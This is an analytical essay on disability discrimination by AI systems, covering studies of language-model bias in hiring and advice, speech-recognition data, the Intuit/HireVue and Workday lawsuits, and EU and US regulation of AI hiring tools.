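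Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026), in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring*, used candidates whose qualifications also varied, which is closer to real recruitment. Across 177 occupations, aligned models (those further trained to follow instructions and human norms) chose disabled candidates 6% less often than otherwise identical ones. They chose women 13% more often than men and Black candidates 8% more often than white ones. The disability result was an average, and some models favoured disabled candidates, so an employer's choice of model can affect disabled applicants' chances.

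Human employers did much worse in earlier experiments, in which researchers sent them fictitious applications and disabled applicants received 41% fewer positive responses. The comparison is rough because the models saw different applications and made a different kind of decision. Still, it is a serious point in AI's favour, since an employer that replaced a biased recruiter with one of these models might treat disabled applicants better.

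Developers could nevertheless reduce the remaining penalty. Wang and colleagues compared ten models before and after alignment and found that alignment worsened the disability penalty by 152%, while it increased the advantages for women and Black candidates. They then examined the safety portion of the alignment data for Olmo 3, whose training data is open. Examples that advocated equal standing for disabled people were 34% rarer than those for gender and 40% rarer than those for race. This matches the interviewees' account of safety work that concentrated on race and gender. It does not prove that the shortage of examples caused the penalty. Testing that would require retraining the model with more of them.

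In *ABLEIST*, Phutane, Jung and colleagues (2025) had six models write 2,820 conversations between hiring managers about job applicants. When the applicant had a disability, 99.7% of the conversations contained at least one of eight kinds of harm, compared with 43.3% for applicants with no stated identity. For example, the models questioned whether a blind teacher could manage a class, or valued an applicant mainly as a symbol of diversity. But the definitions of harm were broad enough to include unrequested offers of assistive technology and a remark that someone with the right tools could be as productive as anyone else. A manager who raises such tools may be patronising the applicant, or may be starting the search for reasonable accommodation that Quinn wants. The 99.7% figure is therefore weak evidence of how many applicants the models would reject.

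The same difficulty arises when disabled people ask for advice. In *Are we writing an advice column for Spock here?*, Wohn, Çarık and colleagues (2026) collected 345,000 answers from six models to everyday dilemmas, such as whether to join colleagues for drinks. When the user mentioned being autistic, the models more often advised against social events, confrontation, new experiences and romance. The researchers also interviewed 11 autistic people, some of whom found this caution supportive and others infantilising. A user hoping to make friends would get the wrong answer because of a stereotype, though one who is tired of parties might welcome the advice.

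Mentioning a disability in a question can also make an AI model's answer less accurate. *AccessEval* (Panda, Agarwal and Patel, 2025) compared 21 models' answers to questions with and without a disability in them. For GPT-4o, answer quality, as graded by another AI model, was at least 5% lower in 49% of the pairs when the question mentioned a disability. This figure counts only declines, some of which would occur by chance, and questions about disability may be harder to answer. Individual mistakes are more convincing evidence. For example, one small Llama model suggested text-to-speech software for people with hearing impairments, who need speech-to-text.

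Most of the models in these tests date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better.

### Whether representative data can be enough

Quinn argues in paragraph 69 that collecting representative data on disability is difficult but possible. Critics such as Jutta Treviranus, a Canadian specialist in inclusive design, doubt that such data would solve the problem. Systems built on statistics work best for people near the average. Disabled people differ from one another as well as from the majority, so someone with an unusual combination of impairments may resemble almost nobody in the data, however large the dataset is.

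The speech competition partly tests this argument, because Zheng and colleagues reported how much error rates varied between speakers. The standard deviation in brackets measures that variation.

| Speakers | Whisper, average error rate | Winning system, average error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Parkinson's disease | 18.5% (19.3 points) | 9.6% (14.0 points) |
| ALS | 16.3% (10.3 points) | 5.1% (3.3 points) |

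Training on disabled people's speech roughly halved the average error for speakers with Parkinson's and narrowed the differences between them. This counts against the strongest version of the criticism, that more data would do little for people far from the average. But the new average was 9.6% with a standard deviation of 14 points, and since an error rate can't fall below zero, some speakers must still have had error rates above 20%.

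About three-quarters of the speech in the collection came from people with Parkinson's, whom the project had recruited first. The final test included too few people with Down syndrome or cerebral palsy, or who had had a stroke, for Zheng and colleagues to analyse those groups separately. Further recruitment can correct some of this imbalance. *When Audio-Language Models Fail to Leverage Multimodal Context for Dysarthric Speech Recognition* (2026) describes a version of the data set with 959 speakers, although they still come from the same five groups.

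One reply to Treviranus is to adapt a system to each person, as one competition team did by adjusting its model to individual voices. Another is to offer people an alternative to the system. An applicant whose speech resembles nobody else's would gain more from a written interview than from a system trained on more recordings of other people. Quinn supports such alternatives, so he and his critics disagree less about what companies should do than about what they can achieve with better data.

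Collecting the data also puts privacy at risk. A voice can identify a speaker even after their name is removed, and a video of someone asking for help with a label may show their home or their medicine. Be My Eyes removes personal information from the data attached to a video, but this does not alter the video itself. Privacy rules can also keep disabled people out of the data. In its earlier phases, the speech project could not accept residents of Texas, Washington or its home state of Illinois because of state laws.

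Companies can reduce this risk by keeping the data they collect for training separate from what they ask of each user. An applicant who discloses a disability to a hiring system could face the penalty that Kamruzzaman and Kim measured, while a paid volunteer who records speech for a university does not. Better speech recognition may not require users to disclose a diagnosis. *When Audio-Language Models Fail to Leverage Multimodal Context for Dysarthric Speech Recognition* tested speech models that were given clinical information about each speaker. One model retrained to use this information performed as well with wrong details as with correct ones, and another improved only slightly with correct details in some conditions.

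## What complaints, lawsuits and regulation show about remedies

In 2021, Quinn counted only a handful of formal complaints and lawsuits, perhaps because people often cannot tell that a machine has put them at a disadvantage. He adds that trade agreements protecting the confidentiality of digital products make discrimination even harder to reveal.

Two American hiring cases test his point (d), on redress. Both were brought under US discrimination laws much older than his report, and the United States has never ratified the Disability Convention, so neither is evidence of his influence.

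### A deaf employee's video interview

D.K., a Deaf Pawnee woman, worked each tax season from late 2019 for Intuit, which makes TurboTax. By 2021 she was supporting a team of about 400 tax staff, and she earned a bonus every year. When she applied for promotion to seasonal manager in 2024, Intuit asked her to record a video interview on HireVue's platform. This account comes from *Complaint of Discrimination* (2025), by the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which represents her. Intuit and HireVue both reject the complaint.

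D.K. asked for a human captioner. She alleges that Intuit refused and told her that HireVue's software had subtitles, according to New England Biz Law Update (2025). She says there were no subtitles when the interview began, so she had to rely on her browser's automatic captions, which can be inaccurate. Intuit did not promote her, and she received feedback to "practice active listening".

The ACLU claims under the federal Americans with Disabilities Act and Colorado law that Intuit failed to provide a reasonable accommodation and that HireVue's speech recognition was likely to misinterpret the complainant's deaf accent and lower her score. It also claims race discrimination, because such software tends to make more mistakes with Indigenous speakers of English.

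Intuit told the trade publication HR Dive that the allegations had no merit and that it gives all candidates reasonable accommodations. HireVue's chief executive said that Intuit had not used a HireVue AI assessment. If he is right, the claim about automated scoring fails, but the captioning claim would survive, because a deaf applicant who cannot follow the questions is at a disadvantage whether software or a person scores her answers.

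D.K. could not tell whether software had scored her. Even with support from four legal organisations, she had to base her argument on what HireVue's platform can do and on research on similar software. If Intuit had followed Quinn's point (a), on transparency, she would have known this before she recorded anything.

Her lawyers filed the complaint in March 2025 with Colorado's civil rights agency and the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC). Workers must normally complain to such an agency before they can sue. Public Justice, one of the organisations representing her, reports no ruling or settlement on its case page, *D.K. v. Intuit/Hirevue*.

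### Mobley v. Workday

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, sued the software company Workday in February 2023. He alleges that since 2017 he has applied for more than 100 jobs at companies using Workday's screening tools and been rejected every time. One rejection came less than an hour after he applied at 12:55 a.m.

Mobley's disability claim concerns the personality tests and other assessments that many of these employers required. He alleges that these assessments are likely to reveal mental health conditions and to give people with depression or anxiety worse results. This is a disparate impact claim, meaning that an apparently neutral practice harms one group more than others. Unlike D.K., he does not claim that anyone refused him an accommodation.

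In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin ruled in *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* (Lin, 2024) that Workday could be liable as an agent of the employers if, as Mobley alleged, they had handed part of their hiring to its tools. She rejected Workday's argument that discrimination law did not cover it because it only sells software, but dismissed Mobley's claim that Workday intended to discriminate. The ruling gives applicants in other cases a possible way to sue the developer as well as the employer. She did not find that Workday's tools discriminated against anyone, because at that stage a judge assumes that the plaintiff's facts are true.

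A second plaintiff, Jill Hughes, argues in her disability claim that screening tools can infer physical illnesses such as cancer or asthma from medical leave or gaps in employment, HR Dive reported. Lin dismissed an earlier version of the claim in March 2026 because it contained too few facts. She allowed the new version to go ahead in June, according to *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*, by Maatman, Brown and Underwood. In that procedural ruling, she decided only that Hughes had permission to add the new allegations, not whether they were true.

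Hughes's theory is relevant to Workday's main defence. The company told Fortune (2025) that its tools look only at qualifications and are not trained to use, or even identify, protected characteristics such as disability. But a tool can penalise an applicant for a year away from work without any record of the chemotherapy that caused it. If a tool cannot identify disabled applicants, its developer also cannot see how they fare without testing it separately on people whose disabilities are known.

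The court must now decide whether applicants can sue as a group. In September 2026 they asked it to approve nationwide classes for race, sex, age and disability. On 10 November Workday opposed this and also asked the court to break up an existing group of more than 15,000 people with age claims, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). The hearing is on 9 March 2027. The size of the existing group is weak evidence of how common discrimination is, because its members chose to join and Workday argues that there is no evidence its AI scored most of them. It is also not evidence of disability discrimination, since the group's claims are about age.

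Workday also points out that applicants reported the same results, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not. This is not strong evidence, because the applicants were not a random sample. People who join a lawsuit over rejections will mostly have been rejected everywhere, whether or not the employer used the feature.

Most applications also end in rejection. Employers using Workday's recruiting software received more than 356 million applications in 2024 and made more than 27 million offers, according to the plaintiffs' figures in BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026). At that rate, roughly one offer for every 13 applications, 100 applications would bring seven or eight offers, so Mobley's record is unusual. But people's chances differ widely, and a long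 run of rejections is not enough to establish why someone was rejected.

Better evidence would come from comparing how often disabled and non-disabled applicants reach the next stage with each feature switched on and off. Workday says the data from the case do not even include applicants' ages. Disability is probably even harder to identify, because a graduation date suggests someone's age but few people put a diagnosis on their CV.

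Public agencies may be able to investigate a product without waiting for an applicant to gather the evidence. In October 2026 the ACLU asked California's civil rights agency to investigate Criteria Corporation, whose Emotify test asks applicants to match facial expressions to emotions. ACLU (2026) argues that the test closely resembles clinical tests for autism and may screen out qualified autistic people. An investigator could check the resemblance by comparing the tests, but would need applicants' results to find out how many people Emotify excluded.

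### Complaining to the company

Mobley's lawsuit will be four years old by the March hearing. Few employers keep a job open that long, so a rejected applicant needs a quicker way to have a decision reviewed. Principle 31 of the UN Guiding Principles lists tests for a company's complaints process, including clear time frames, learning from complaints, and consulting the people who will use the process about its design.

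If D.K.'s account is accurate, Intuit's internal channels failed several of these tests. Its interview invitation gave an address for technical support but no information about accommodations. D.K. knew how to ask for captioning because she already worked there, but an outside applicant might not have known. In 2023 she had warned the head of Intuit's accessibility team that HireVue might exclude disabled applicants. He or she promised to look into it, but D.K. never heard of any action, and a year later Intuit sent her to the same platform. A process that met the tests would have given her a deadline for an answer, and Intuit could have learned from her warning before anyone lost a promotion.

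In their quoted replies to these cases, Intuit, HireVue and Workday defended their products but did not mention any process for reviewing a rejected applicant's result. Workday told Fortune that its customers have full control over hiring. Even if employers make the final decision, they cannot easily explain a score that a supplier's software produced. The employer and the supplier would need to agree in advance who reviews a complaint and who can correct the software.

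Some laws already make companies offer a review. Article 22 of the EU's data protection regulation gives people the right, in many cases, to human intervention and to contest the result when a company makes an important decision entirely by automated means. In 2023 the EU's highest court held that producing a credit score can count as such a decision if a lender relies heavily on the score. The same reasoning could apply to hiring scores. In the United States, applicants sued the hiring platform Eightfold AI in January 2026, arguing that its rankings are a kind of credit report. The law on such reports requires disclosure and the correction of disputed data, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *AI Weeds Out Older and Minority Job Applicants, Lawsuit Against Workday Claims*.

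Neither law was designed for disabled people. Someone could use the American law to correct a factual error, such as a wrong employment date, but if software gives a low mark to an applicant who stutters, there may be no error of that kind to correct. She needs a different test, or a person who can judge her answers without marking her down for pauses.

### What the law now requires

The EU AI Act comes closest to making Quinn's recommendations compulsory, though he cannot have prompted it, because the European Commission proposed it before he wrote his report. The Act classes most AI used to select job applicants as high-risk. Article 16 requires developers of high-risk systems to meet EU accessibility rules, and article 26 requires employers to tell applicants when they use one. Article 86 lets people ask for an explanation of the system's role in a decision that significantly affects them.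 Of the Act's provisions, those on notice and explanation would have helped D.K. most, since she could not establish whether AI had scored her.

The Act's fundamental rights assessment is narrower than the one Quinn wants. Article 27 requires public bodies, private providers of public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance to assess the risks to people before they use a high-risk system. They must also plan how people can complain. Ordinary private employers do not have to do either, and the article does not require anyone to consult disabled people's organisations.

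These duties for high-risk hiring systems were due to apply from August 2026. In May 2026 EU negotiators agreed to postpone them until December 2027.

The EU has also cut back its law on due diligence, the subject of Quinn's point (c). The Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive of 2024 requires large companies to look for and address harm to human rights, and to run a complaints procedure. In December 2025 negotiators agreed to limit it to companies with more than 5,000 employees and a turnover above €1.5 billion, and to delay compliance until July 2029. They also dropped an EU-wide rule on when victims can sue. For companies still covered, the directive applies mainly to their own operations, their suppliers and the distribution of their products. It does not generally cover how customers use a product, so it would generally miss the harm caused when employers use a hiring tool.

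In the United States, the EEOC withdrew its documents on AI and workplace discrimination after President Trump's orders on AI in early 2025, HR Dive reported. These included 2022 advice on how disability law applies to hiring software. The law still requires employers to provide reasonable accommodation, and they can still be liable for a tool that a supplier built.

*AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law* (Mills, 2026) reports that a federal memo in June 2026 went further, arguing that enforcement over disparate impact conflicts with Title VII, the main law on race and sex discrimination at work. Disability claims have firmer support because the Americans with Disabilities Act itself prohibits selection tests that screen out disabled people, unless the tests are job-related and necessary for the business.

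Federal enforcement was limited even before this. The EEOC backed Mobley with a brief but had not sued an employer over its use of AI, according to Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026). Seyfarth points out that the software behind the EEOC's 2023 settlement with the tutoring company iTutorGroup simply asked for applicants' dates of birth and rejected older people. That requires no AI, though many reports described the settlement as the first AI hiring case.

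Local rules can fill part of the gap. Since 2023, New York City has required employers to audit automated hiring tools and tell candidates about them. The audits must compare results by sex and by race or ethnicity, but they need not compare them by disability, so a tool that rejects most applicants who stutter could still pass.

### The argument over binding rules

In a 2026 report to the Human Rights Council, the UN human rights office called for effective regulation and due diligence requirements for companies throughout the AI supply chain, and for a right to challenge decisions made with AI. CADE's *UN rights office calls for stronger human rights checks on AI systems* summarises the report without singling out disability. The report is advisory, like Quinn's recommendations, but is addressed mainly to governments, which can make rules.

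The best argument for binding rules is that voluntary ones have the least effect on the companies that most need to change. By D.K.'s account, Intuit didn't answer her warning and lost nothing as a result. A company with a faulty tool also has a reason not to measure the fault, because the results could help someone sue the company. If every developer had to test its product with disabled people, none could gain an advantage by not knowing about its product's faults.

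Companies object to the cost of testing. This objection is weak for a developer like Workday, which can spread the cost across many customers. Workday says more than 11,500 organisations use its software. The objection is stronger for a small employer, which may have too few disabled applicants a year to calculate a reliable error rate. Workday also says that each customer switches on and configures the features, so a developer cannot test every version in use. The developer could test the common settings, while employers check their own cut-offs and offer alternatives.

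Another objection is that a company might have to assess the same system under data protection, AI and due diligence law. The AI Act partly addresses this by letting an organisation build its fundamental rights assessment on the data protection assessment it has already done. Combining the assessments is sensible as long as somebody still asks how the tool treats disabled people.

Companies also want to protect trade secrets. They have a fair claim to keep their source code private, but publishing error rates would not expose it, and a regulator or court can examine sensitive material in confidence. The American Bazaar reported that Workday says it rigorously tests its tools for harm to protected groups. In a ruling on evidence, the court ordered Workday to hand over documents on workforce demographics, but Duane Morris' *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* also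 describes the ruling as guidance for companies on protecting their bias-testing data. Protecting that data may encourage honest internal testing, but it leaves applicants without the evidence they most need. If companies had to publish summary results, applicants would get the error rates and companies could still keep their internal discussions private.

In April 2026 Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block a Colorado law that would have required companies that build or use AI for hiring, lending and admissions to carry out impact assessments, make disclosures and take steps against discrimination. The US Justice Department joined the case against the law two weeks later, according to Tech Counsel Tracker's *AI Hiring Screening*.
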